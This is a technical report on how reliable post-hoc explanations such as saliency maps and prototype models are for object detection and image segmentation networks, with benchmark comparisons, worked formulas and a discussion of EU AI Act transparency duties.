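# Reliability of Post-Hoc Explanations for Object Detection and Image Segmentation Models

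## What detection and segmentation models output, and what an explanation of them is

An object detection model (a detector) draws a box around each object it finds in a picture and names the object. An image segmentation model (a segmenter) assigns every pixel to a class such as road, car or sky. Engineers build detectors into cars, robots and surveillance cameras, and doctors use segmenters to outline organs and tumours in scans. Almost all of these models are deep neural networks with millions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from the weights why a model produced a particular box or outline.

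Post-hoc explanations aim to show why a model produced a given output, and are computed after training without changing the model. The usual form is the saliency map, a heatmap that scores each pixel by its importance to one output. These maps often look convincing, but that doesn't make them reliable. Researchers have studied their reliability much less for detectors and segmenters than for image classifiers, which are simpler models that give one label to a whole image.

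### One street scene, two kinds of output

*The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler et al., 2016) presents street images shot through a car's windscreen in 50 cities. One from a German city might show parked cars along a road, a cyclist in the middle distance, two pedestrians, and sky between the roofs. Annotators labeled 5,000 of the images in fine detail, spending more than an hour and a half on each. On average, one such image contains 7 people and about 12 vehicles.

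For this photograph, a detector returns a list of entries, each with a class, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a rectangle (a bounding box) defined by four coordinates. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a current real-time detector that returns at most 300 entries per image, with six numbers in each. The same model can also give a dense output, with four box numbers and one score per class at each of 8,400 positions, or 705,600 numbers for 80 classes. Many of these numbers are for a car that was also detected at a neighbouring position, and a step called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates.

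Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions likely to contain an object, then classify each region and adjust its box. One-stage detectors such as YOLO predict boxes and classes in a single pass. *Explaining What Machines See* (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025), a review of explanation methods for detectors, notes that some of these methods work on only one of the two designs.

A segmentation model outputs one raw score, called a logit, for each class at every pixel. The softmax function turns each pixel's logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the most probable class becomes the pixel's label. The Cityscapes benchmark has 19 evaluation classes and two-megapixel images, so the full output for one street scene is roughly 38 million numbers. This basic form, called semantic segmentation, merges two cars that overlap in the image into a single "car" region, whereas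 instance segmentation gives each car its own mask.

### Measuring accuracy

Intersection over union (IoU) scores a detector's box against the box an annotator drew. It is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If the annotator's box around a car measures 100 by 100 pixels and the detector's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. The detector's box counts as a hit at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75.

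Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are hits, and recall is the share of the real objects that it found. Accepting boxes at a lower confidence raises recall and usually lowers precision. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Object Detectors* (2021) defines average precision (AP) as the area under the curve of precision against recall for one class, and mean average precision (mAP) as the mean of AP over all classes. The most common version of mAP is named after COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 2.5 million labelled objects, described in *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014). This version also averages over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, as *ODOR* (2023), the report of an object-recognition contest, explains. On this measure, the YOLO26 models score between 40.9 and 57.5 out of 100, and *GTR* (2026) reports 59.4 for the largest version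 of another real-time detector.

The same idea applies to pixels in segmentation. For each class, IoU is TP / (TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of pixels correctly given the class label, FP is the number wrongly given it, and FN is the number that should have it but don't.

### Why a box or a mask is not an explanation

A detector with a high mAP puts its boxes in the right places, but neither the score nor the boxes show what in the image produced them, because a detector may use evidence outside the box. In *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) address the objection that the box already shows what mattered, and sinks are one of their counterexamples. They made a saliency map for each sink that a detector had found in COCO images, by covering random parts of the image and recording how the detection changed. They then cropped,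 aligned and averaged the maps. The average had high values just above the sink. They then realised that the detector had learned to use the tap, which stands just above the sink in most pictures but which COCO's annotators had not counted as part of it.

Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019), in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, found the same dependence on surroundings in segmenters. In a Cityscapes scene, the label "rider" on a person depended on the motorbike underneath. In a COCO picture, a segmenter labelled a cow as a horse, but the label changed to cow when they blanked out everything except the animal. This test is stronger evidence than a heatmap alone, and it establishes that the surroundings caused the mistake. Their more specific explanation, that the road caused it because the training images showed horses on roads more often than cows, is an interpretation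 of the heatmap.

Many methods trace evidence inside a network using two quantities, the first of which is the feature map. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. The next layer applies its own filters to those grids. In *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*, Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers (2020) built heatmaps from different layers of a segmenter trained on Cityscapes. The earliest layers gave edge-like patterns. Past the middle of the network, heatmaps looked more like the output mask with each later layer. So a heatmap from a late layer can fit an object closely partly because of the layer's position in the network.

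The other quantity is the gradient ∂y/∂a, the rate at which an output number y changes when a pixel value a changes slightly. It describes only small changes, so a pixel on the tap may have a gradient near zero even though the model would no longer detect the sink if the whole tap disappeared.

### Explaining afterwards, or building a readable model

Some models need no separate explanation because they are interpretable by design, meaning that they compute their outputs through parts a person can understand. Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad give short decision trees and linear models with few features as examples. In vision models, these parts can be named concepts or prototypes, which are stored patches of training images that the model compares with a new image. A post-hoc explanation is separate from the model, so it can differ from what the model actually computes.

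A part of a model that is designed to be readable may not actually determine the model's output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), writing about language models, insist that claims of inherent interpretability must be verified. Their example is attention, a set of internal weights that some researchers took for a readable account of a network's decisions until others found reasons to doubt it.

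### Faithful, plausible, stable, useful

Jacovi and Goldberg also complain that researchers conflate different virtues of an explanation. This report distinguishes four, and an explanation can have any one of them without another. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation reflects what the model uses. Plausibility is how right it looks to a person. Stability is how well it stays the same when nothing relevant has changed, for instance when the photograph gets very slightly brighter. Usefulness is how much it measurably helps people in a stated task, such as spotting wrong detections.

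The best-known example of a faithful map that looks wrong comes from an image classifier. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that recognised horses with high accuracy on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of photographs. For some horse pictures, the heatmap was brightest in the lower left corner, far from any horse. About one fifth of the horse images had a source tag there, in effect a watermark. Removing the tag greatly weakened the "horse" score, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". Anyone judging by appearance would have rejected the map as faulty, but the fault was in the model. The classifier was an older type of model, not a neural network; a neural network tested alongside it relied on the horse and rider. Petsiuk and colleagues later grouped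 the saliency maps of detectors on COCO to look for similar anomalies and found none.

The reverse case is a program that only traces the edges in a photograph. Its output is plausible, because it follows the cyclist's outline and looks like a sensible heatmap, and stable, because it is the same every time. But it contains no information about the detector, which the program never uses. Some published methods come close to this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), citing earlier tests, states the principle that a method explains nothing about a model if its output stays the same after the model's weights are randomised.

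Stability and faithfulness can also conflict. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026) compared attribution methods, which produce importance scores, on three segmenters. The most faithful method, which hides squares of the image in turn and records the drop in the class score, was also the least stable under slight noise, blur and changes in brightness. A gradient-based method was the most stable but less faithful. The study's measure of faithfulness also hides pixels and records the drop in the same score, so it probably favours the method that hides squares. A network may reach the same answer through different reasoning after a small change to the image, and a faithful map should then change too. If similar inputs always got similar outputs through similar reasoning, a common assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg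 list, a faithful explanation would have to be stable and the trade-off should not arise.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give an example for text that carries over easily to images. In the image version, a heatmap would show a blob on a random object when the detector is right and on empty sky when it is wrong. A person checking detections would soon learn to distrust the ones with sky blobs and would do better with the maps than without them, even though the blobs have nothing to do with how the detector reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that better performance by users cannot count as evidence of faithfulness.

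The remaining combinations are easier to see:

- A map can be faithful and useless if its scores lie scattered over thousands of pixels and nobody can make anything of them.
- If every map covers its pedestrian neatly, whether the detection is right or wrong, the maps are plausible and stable and still give a checker no help.
- Two nearly identical video frames may yield one map centred on the pedestrian's head and another on the feet. Each is plausible, and together they are not stable.

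The main danger is an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that such an explanation can lead a user to believe in a rationale the model never followed. Inspecting the map more closely does not help because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people who could judge whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers rely on proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem. Segmentation researchers have been slow to use even these proxies and, according to Sakib and colleagues, have almost always judged attribution maps by how they look.

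### The target score

An attribution method explains a single number, the target score. For a classifier, this is simply the score of the class in question. When a detector outputs 300 boxes or a segmentation model outputs 38 million pixel probabilities, the user has to choose how to get one number from them, and the attribution map depends on that choice.

Petsiuk and colleagues write each candidate detection as a vector with three parts: the box corners L, an objectness score O (the probability that the box contains any object at all) and the class probabilities P. Explaining one class probability alone did not work well. With the detector YOLOv3, the popular classifier method Grad-CAM produced maps that lit up all objects of similar classes instead of the one in the box. Such a target also leaves the position of the box unexplained. And there is a further difficulty for any method that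 covers parts of the image: the detector then returns a new set of candidates, none of which is marked as the successor of the old one. Their solution is to compare the target detection t with every new candidate j,

s(t, j) = IoU(L_t, L_j) × cos(P_t, P_j) × O_j,

and to take the highest value as the target score. The middle factor, cosine similarity, equals 1 when the two sets of class probabilities have the same proportions. If the best match after covering the tap overlaps the old box with an IoU of 0.8, has a class similarity of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.7, the score is 0.50. Because the factors multiply, one low value is enough to pull the whole score down. The price is that the map no longer separates a box that moved from a class that changed. The gain is that the target need not be a detection the model made. For a backpack that the detector had missed, the map was still bright on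 the straps.

For a segmenter, one picks a set of pixels and combines their scores. Vinogradova and colleagues sum a class's logits over the set, which can be a single pixel, one object or the whole image. Sakib and colleagues average the class's probability inside a mask. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) describes the general form, a weighted sum of per-pixel explanations with weight zero outside the region of interest. The same choice arises in *Aggregated Attributions for Explanatory Analysis of 3D Segmentation Models* (2024), where each voxel of a medical scan, the 3D equivalent of a pixel, has one score per class.

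These choices affect the explanation. The probability of "car" can rise because the evidence for "bus" has weakened, even if the logit for "car" stays the same. The choice of region matters too. In one of Hoyer and colleagues' street scenes, the segmenter correctly labelled a cyclist's legs as "rider" but mislabelled the upper body as "person". They explained each part separately and found that the bicycle mattered for the legs but not for the upper body. Averaging over the whole cyclist would have blurred this difference, which bears on the error. Even a single-pixel target can produce a heatmap that is too broad. Vinogradova and colleagues point out that theirs can extend beyond the pixel's receptive field, which is the only part of the image that can affect its label.

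### Kinds of evidence

Claims about the reliability of these maps rest on five kinds of evidence. A proof establishes what a method must do, or cannot do, for every model that meets certain assumptions. In a controlled test, researchers change a known factor, such as the model's weights, a region of the image or a fault planted in the training data, and check whether the map changes accordingly. A comparison with annotations checks the map against outlines that people drew, which tests plausibility more than faithfulness. A case report, like that of the horse watermark, describes a real fault and what researchers learned about it from a map. Experiments with people are the only kind of evidence that measures usefulness. Petsiuk and colleagues provided every kind except proof for a single method, all of it on detectors. This range is unusual for detectors because, as Sakib and colleagues find,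 most attribution methods and the protocols for evaluating them were made for image classification.

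## Why deployed models are not built to be interpretable

Researchers have built object detectors and segmentation models that are interpretable by design, but most teams still use ordinary neural networks and explain them afterwards, if at all. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, reviewed 53 papers on the part-prototype model, a leading interpretable design, and found that it has not spread widely and often performs worse than opaque models. People give several reasons why interpretable designs are not used more, but the evidence for these reasons is uneven.

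### Accuracy, speed and reused networks

Benchmarks rank models by accuracy, and the margins are sometimes tiny. *A Comprehensive Study on Medical Image Segmentation using Deep Neural Networks* (Dao and Ly, 2025) tracks progress through public rankings by Dice score, an overlap measure much like IoU (2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)). In its 2022 ranking for Kvasir-SEG, a set of colonoscopy images with outlined polyps, the top method scores 0.941 and a close rival 0.939. On a second endoscopy dataset, three recent models score 0.949, 0.948 and 0.947. Dice measures only overlap, so a method that gave up 0.03 to make its reasoning readable would lose its place in either ranking and get no credit for being interpretable.

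Speed matters too, especially for live video. Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues (2024), in *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models*, note that one-stage detectors suit real-time work but are often somewhat less accurate than slower two-stage detectors. Elhadri and colleagues report that prototype models often run more slowly than opaque ones. But PIEDet, a prototype detector described below, runs slightly faster than its opaque baseline. Prototype models can also take longer to train, because training has several stages and many settings to tune.

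Teams also rarely train a network from scratch. Instead, they adapt a backbone, the part of a network that turns an image into feature maps, which someone has already trained on a large dataset. Promptable segmenters such as Meta's Segment Anything models, the third of which came out in November 2025, outline whatever a user points to or names, so a team can get masks without training anything.

*PiPS* (Adamczyk, Zapala and colleagues, 2026) argues that built-in prototypes suit such large models badly because they require compute-heavy training from scratch. This overstates the training needed for ProtoSeg, one of the segmenters it criticises, which started from a pretrained backbone and took at most two days on one consumer graphics card (Sacha, Rymarczyk and colleagues, 2023). But ProtoSeg's results do suggest that a team can't attach prototypes to a finished network and expect good masks.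 While the backbone stayed frozen, ProtoSeg reached a mean IoU (mIoU, the average over classes) of only 31.45 out of 100 on Cityscapes. It reached 65.38 after a second stage that also trained the backbone, though some of that gain may come simply from the extra training.

Other reasons rest on less evidence. Engineers may see no need for an interpretable detector because a box around a pedestrian seems to explain itself. Petsiuk and colleagues answer that objection but do not measure how many engineers share it. Companies may also prefer secrecy. Cynthia Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that companies profit from models that nobody else can inspect. That may well be true of the criminal-risk scores she discusses, but secrecy explains less in computer vision, where anyone can download the weights of many YOLO detectors and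 still not understand how they work.

### How a prototype segmenter works

ProtoSeg adapts an idea from ProtoPNet, an image classifier of 2019 that justifies its answer by pointing to training patches that resemble parts of the new picture. In ProtoSeg, an existing segmentation network called DeepLab turns the image into a coarse grid, with a vector z of 64 numbers at each position. The model also stores ten prototypes per class, each a vector p of the same length. At every position it scores the similarity to every prototype as

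log( (‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε) ),

where ‖z − p‖² is the squared distance between the two vectors and ε is a tiny constant. At a squared distance of 9 the score is about 0.11, at 1 it is about 0.69, and it becomes very large when the vectors coincide. A final layer adds up these similarities for each class, using one weight for each pair of prototype and class. The weights start at 1 for a prototype's own class and −0.5 for every other class, and a late training stage adjusts them. The totals give the class probabilities, and interpolation enlarges the coarse grid to the size of the image.

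Another late step replaces each prototype with the vector of the closest patch in the training images, so that a person can look at the patch. On Cityscapes, separate prototypes for "person" responded to the legs, the torso and the boundary with the background. Without a penalty for overlap, prototypes of one class tend to respond to the same area, so Sacha, Rymarczyk and their co-workers added one. On Cityscapes, the penalty reduced the overlap between the most active regions of two prototypes of the same class from an IoU of 58 to 24 and raised the model's mIoU from 61.60 to 67.23.

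A segmentation model labels every position in an image, so an interpretable one needs an explanation for each label, and each explanation can be long. In *Multi-Scale Grouped Prototypes for Interpretable Semantic Segmentation*, Porta, Dalsasso and colleagues (2024) counted the prototypes that had a non-negligible weight for each class. ProtoSeg averaged 134 per class on Cityscapes. The complete explanation for labelling one position "car" is therefore a weighted sum of more than a hundred similarities, which few people would want to inspect even though they could.

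Their own model, ScaleProtoSeg, reduces the count to about 13. It learns prototypes at four scales, from small details to wide context, and combines them into three groups per class. A group responds strongly only if all its members do. In the Cityscapes class "car", one group responds to the bottom of the vehicle, one to the top and one to the main body.

Image size is another obstacle. According to Elhadri and colleagues, most vision models of this type build on backbones trained on images of 224 by 224 pixels, whereas a mammogram has millions of pixels and a scanned tissue slide can have billions. Most of these models also assign only one label per image.

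### What the prototypes cost in accuracy

ProtoSeg and ScaleProtoSeg both build on DeepLabv2, an opaque network published in 2017, so DeepLabv2 is the natural baseline. Porta and colleagues report mIoU for all three models on Pascal VOC (photographs with 20 kinds of object), Cityscapes, and ADE20K (scenes with 150 classes).

| Data | DeepLabv2 (opaque) | ProtoSeg | ScaleProtoSeg |
|---|---|---|---|
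| Pascal VOC, test | 79.70 | 72.92 | 72.35 |
| Cityscapes, test | 70.40 | 67.04 | 68.52 |
| ADE20K, validation | 34.00 | 29.67 | 34.18 |

ProtoSeg scores 6.8 points lower than the opaque network on Pascal VOC and 3.4 points lower on Cityscapes. ScaleProtoSeg does better than ProtoSeg on Cityscapes and roughly matches the opaque network on ADE20K, where its lead of 0.18 points is no larger than the variation between its own training runs.

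The ProtoSeg paper calls its accuracy comparable to the baseline, which is generous for Pascal VOC. The comparison is also uneven, because the DeepLabv2 scores come from a network pretrained on COCO, while the ProtoSeg scores in the table come from one pretrained on ImageNet, a classification dataset that worked better for ProtoSeg. With COCO pretraining for both, the gap grows to 11.0 points on Pascal VOC and 13.6 on Cityscapes. However, the ProtoSeg runs left out a refinement step from the DeepLab paper that can raise accuracy, so the prototypes may not explain the whole loss. The gap was smaller on microscope images of fruit-fly larvae. There, U-Net, an opaque network common in medical imaging, scored 78.74 and its prototype version scored 76.58, but the test set had only ten images.

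DeepLabv2 is also an old baseline. Adamczyk and colleagues list 85.70 on Pascal VOC for its successor, DeepLabV3. Someone choosing a segmenter now would compare ScaleProtoSeg with that network or a newer one, and would see a larger drop in score.

PiPS, the method of Adamczyk and colleagues, adds post-hoc prototype explanations to a network without changing its predictions, so it loses no accuracy. It rotates the coordinates of the last feature vectors and applies the same rotation to the weights of the final layer, so the two rotations cancel. PiPS is trained to find a rotation in which each coordinate responds to a small, compact area. The prototypes it shows are the training patches where each coordinate was strongest.

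However, any rotation would preserve the predictions, so the unchanged accuracy can't show that the chosen rotation matches how the network divides up its evidence. PiPS also searches for matching patches only inside the predicted mask, so it could not have pointed to the road in the picture where Hoyer and colleagues' segmenter mistook a cow for a horse.

### A detector with prototypes

Xiang, Dai and colleagues (2026) report that *PIEDet* improved accuracy, whereas ProtoSeg reduced it. PIEDet is a one-stage detector that works on three feature grids, a fine one for small objects and coarser ones for medium and large objects. For each grid, it learns one prototype vector per class and one for the background. At every position, it takes the dot product of the local feature vector and each prototype, adds a constant for the class and maps the result to a score between 0 and 1. It uses these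 scores to decide the class. It also enlarges them to image size and averages them over the three grids to produce the explanation map.

The baseline is YOLOv8, a detector from 2023, and the measure is mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Data | YOLOv8 (opaque) | PIEDet |
|---|---|---|
| ExDark (low light) | 64.4 | 69.1 |
| RTTS (real haze) | 74.4 | 76.0 |
| VOC2012-FOG (artificial haze) | 58.9 | 63.7 |
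| VOC2012 (normal light) | 62.3 | 66.3 |

PIEDet also processes 137 images per second, compared with 133 for YOLOv8. Xiang and colleagues fixed a single random seed, so it is hard to know how much the gains would vary between training runs, but they are all in the same direction.

PIEDet is less clearly interpretable by design. Its prototypes are abstract vectors, whereas each ProtoSeg prototype corresponds to a real image patch that a person can look at. Its scoring step also resembles the end of YOLOv8's class branch, which takes the dot product of the local features and a learned vector for each class, adds a constant and passes the result through the same squashing function. PIEDet's additions are mostly in training, where one penalty keeps the class vectors distinct and another encourages high responses inside the annotated boxes and low responses outside them. The second penalty makes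 the response maps harder to trust, because a map trained to fill the annotated box will tend to look right even if the features inside it carry information from the surroundings. Each map also covers a whole class, so two pedestrians share one map, and the maps don't explain the positions of the box edges, which a separate branch predicts.

Xiang and colleagues compared these maps with five post-hoc methods using insertion and deletion scores, which track the class score as the highest-ranked pixels are added or removed. On ExDark, ODAM, a gradient-based method for detectors, beat PIEDet on both insertion (0.191 against 0.162, higher is better) and deletion (0.357 against 0.379, lower is better). On the two hazy datasets, PIEDet led on insertion and ODAM on deletion. By this measure, the built-in maps are about as faithful as good post-hoc ones. Their clear advantage is speed, as the maps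 for ExDark took about 1,300 seconds with PIEDet, 2,000 with ODAM and nearly 39,000 with the random covering method of Petsiuk and colleagues.

### Rudin's argument and the replies

Rudin argues for readable models because a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, and its user can't tell where. If the explanation agreed with the model in every case, it would be an equivalent model, and nobody would need the original. She also disputes that readable models must be less accurate. Many different models usually fit the same data about equally well, so a readable one is probably among them. Her best examples use tables of meaningful facts, such as criminal records. For images she points to ProtoPNet, which she helped to develop. She concludes that for certain high-stakes decisions nobody should deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. Her weaker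 proposal is that anyone who sells an opaque model should have to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

The accuracy figures support her only in part. On ADE20K, her rule would favour ScaleProtoSeg over DeepLabv2. On Pascal VOC and Cityscapes, the rule doesn't apply because the readable models are less accurate than a 2017 network, and they fall even further short of newer opaque networks. PIEDet meets her accuracy condition, but it is doubtful that it meets her readability condition. It's also hard to say when a loss is too large. A loss of two points of mIoU on Cityscapes might mean slightly ragged edges on buildings or missing parts of cyclists, and an average over 19 classes doesn't show which. Her weaker proposal is still workable, since researchers already publish such comparisons.

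Her logical point holds only for explanations meant to reproduce the model. A saliency map is meant to show which pixels mattered, so it can leave out most of what the model does and still be right. Whether it is right has to be tested.

Others doubt that interpretability should be the goal. In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that doctors should rely on thorough validation of a system instead of explanations of its individual outputs. But validation works only if the test images lack the misleading cues found in the training images. The horse classifier that relied on a watermark scored well on a standard test because the test photographs had the same watermark.

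An interpretable model can help people notice when it has learned a spurious correlation. Elhadri and colleagues show a prototype classifier for skin lesions that had learned to associate coloured patches with benign lesions, because the patches occurred only in images of those lesions in its data. The patch was visible among the model's prototypes. Other researchers have built tools that let people remove such prototypes and retrain the model, although this can reduce accuracy if the removed feature was informative but counterintuitive.

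### Doubts about the prototypes themselves

In a prototype model, the similarities determine the output, whereas no post-hoc method can guarantee that its explanation reflects what the model used. But people see pictures rather than the vectors the model compares, and the pictures can mislead them about what the evidence was or where it was.

*Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) tests whether prototype classifiers correctly show where in the image their evidence lies. These classifiers draw a rectangle around the part of the image that matched a prototype, but they calculate the match late in the network, where each position has already gathered information from far outside the rectangle. The test changes only pixels outside the rectangle, in whatever way most weakens the match inside. If the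 rectangle contained all the evidence, these changes would have no effect. In one example the match lost 75% of its strength, and in another the rectangle moved to a different place.

The test covered four kinds of prototype classifier, using photographs of birds. By most measures, ProtoPNet was the most vulnerable. A training penalty that compares each image with a version showing only the matched area reduced the problem but made training about 40% longer. Carefully chosen pixel changes are a worst case that ordinary photographs won't contain, but they prove that the rectangle did not contain all the evidence the classifier used. Segmenters such as ProtoSeg probably share the weakness because they also match prototypes late in the network, though this is an inference from classifiers.

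In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) found that ProtoPNet can treat two image patches as similar when they don't look alike to a person. Crafted noise or traces of JPEG compression could make its explanations misleading. Elhadri and colleagues reproduce a case in which a related model gave similarity scores above 0.96 to bird patches that people may find quite different. Readers also can't tell from a high score whether colour, shape or texture produced it.

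The segmenters' prototypes do not reliably pick out the same object part from one image to the next. Porta and colleagues scored this consistency out of 100, and ProtoSeg and ScaleProtoSeg scored between 31 and 39 on Pascal VOC and Cityscapes. A prototype that someone has learned to call "the wheel" may therefore mark something else in the next image. Elhadri and colleagues report that training the same model again can also produce different prototypes.

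For these reasons, Elhadri and colleagues conclude that these models are "not intrinsically interpretable in practice". *MonoQPM* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, similarly notes that interpretable architectures often need post-hoc analysis before people can understand them thoroughly. Choosing an interpretable architecture therefore doesn't remove the problem of judging post-hoc explanations, though it may reduce it.

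### What organisations use

The best-known study of how organisations use explanations covers machine learning in general. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people in some thirty organisations. Most of the explanations the interviewees described helped engineers debug models, and few reached the people affected by the models' decisions. The most common kind scored the importance of each input. The interviews show a preference for post-hoc methods across the field, but they don't establish how often teams that build detectors use these methods.

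Andres and colleagues write as though detectors, being complex neural networks, can only be explained post hoc. They use YOLOv8 in two robotic workplaces, one where a person and a robot arm share the space and one where a robot assembles battery kits. They find few industrial examples to cite. These include a study of weld inspection in X-ray images and another that applied Grad-CAM, the heatmap method mentioned earlier, to a YOLO detector for the front and rear cameras of vehicles. Both are research projects, so they don't show what manufacturers put into their products. Andres and colleagues believe that opacity is one of the main reasons companies hesitate to use detectors where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, opaque models have a commercial cost that benchmark rankings don't measure.

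Buyers of medical AI products often learn little about them. Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024), in *A Trustworthy AI Reality-Check*, scored the public documentation of 14 AI products for radiology with European certification. The scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9% of the possible points, with a median of 29.1%. The documentation had major gaps on training data and the limits of safe use. This opacity is more basic than unreadable weights, and an interpretable design would not fix it, because a company can publish just as little about an interpretable model.

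### What the law asks

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires systems classed as high-risk to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. Deployers are the organisations that use the system. Most of the article concerns the instructions for use, which must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight. "Where applicable", they must also describe any capability the system has to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but a system without this capability has nothing to describe. Article 13 therefore doesn't require a particular explanation method or a model that is interpretable by design. The maker of a tumour segmenter could plausibly comply with good documentation and no heatmap, although courts and standards bodies may yet interpret the general duty more strictly.

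Articles 14 and 86 come closer to requiring interpretability. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interpret its output correctly, and mentions interpretation tools as one thing to take into account. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not of how the network produced its output. In the 2024 text, most road vehicles fall outside these duties because separate vehicle-approval rules cover them, so Article 13 does not directly bind the maker of a car's pedestrian detector.

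None of the high-risk duties applies yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law in force since July 2026 moved them to December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

The US Food and Drug Administration and the Canadian and British regulators jointly issued *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024), a set of non-binding guiding principles. Under these principles, manufacturers should provide clear information about a device's intended use, development and performance, and about its logic "when available".

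## How after-the-fact explanations are computed

Most methods for computing post-hoc explanations belong to one of two families. Gradient methods trace the target score back through the network towards the image. Masking methods hide parts of the image, run the model again and record how the output changes, so they need no access to the network's internals. Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad divide the field more finely in their review, but the methods that researchers have tested most belong to these two families.

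Nearly all post-hoc explanation methods were first developed for image classifiers. Adapting one to detection or segmentation usually means changing the number it explains and how precisely it locates the evidence in the image.

### Gradients at the pixels

The simplest saliency map is the gradient of the target score y with respect to each pixel, ∂y/∂xᵢ. A forward pass through the network computes the score. Backpropagation then works from the score back to the pixels, multiplying the derivatives of each layer along the way.

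A network with two pixels is enough to show how this works. Let

y = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 3·ReLU(x₁),

where ReLU is a standard network operation that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With x₁ = x₂ = 1 the score is 4 − 3 = 1. Brightening x₂ slightly raises the score at a rate of 2. Brightening x₁ raises the first term at a rate of 2 but lowers the score through the second at a rate of 3, for a total of −1. The gradient map is therefore (−1, 2).

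*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which changes the backward pass to get cleaner pictures. As *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains, ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at a ReLU that was inactive in the forward pass. Guided backpropagation also blocks any negative signal, and the picture is cleaner because this discards part of the computation. In the example, the second ReLU blocks the −3, so the map becomes (2, 2). It now gives x₁ as much credit as x₂, although brightening x₁ lowers the score.

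Raw gradient maps also look speckled. *SmoothGrad* (2017) averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image:

Ŝ(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ S(x + εᵢ),

where S is any gradient-based map and each εᵢ is a fresh sample of random noise. According to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021), the inventors got sharper maps with noise whose standard deviation was 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, this is about 26 to 51, which a person would see as heavy grain. Fifty copies cost fifty times as much as one map. *SmoothGrad* also combines the averaging with other gradient methods and reports better "visual coherence", which is a gain in plausibility and says little about faithfulness.

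Averaging over small amounts of noise may not fix the more basic problem that gradients describe only small changes. Suppose the score rises with a pixel's brightness x until x = 1 and then stays level, so that y = min(x, 1). At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though the score would fall from 1 to 0 if the pixel went black. Integrated Gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), deals with this by adding up gradients along a straight path from a baseline image x′, often a black one, to the real image x:

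IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Here f is the target score as a function of the image, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying that by the change of 2 gives 1, which equals the difference between the scores at x = 2 and at the baseline. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives the general rule that, for a differentiable f, the attributions of all pixels add up to f(x) − f(x′).

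A computer approximates the integral with a sum. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 20 to 300 steps bring the sum within 5%, and that the choice of baseline remains an open question. The baseline matters because, against a black baseline, a black pixel has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 and gets an attribution of zero however the network uses it. A pedestrian detector that relied on black shoes would therefore get a misleading map. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* acknowledges that the method does not address interactions between inputs or the logic the network applies to them.

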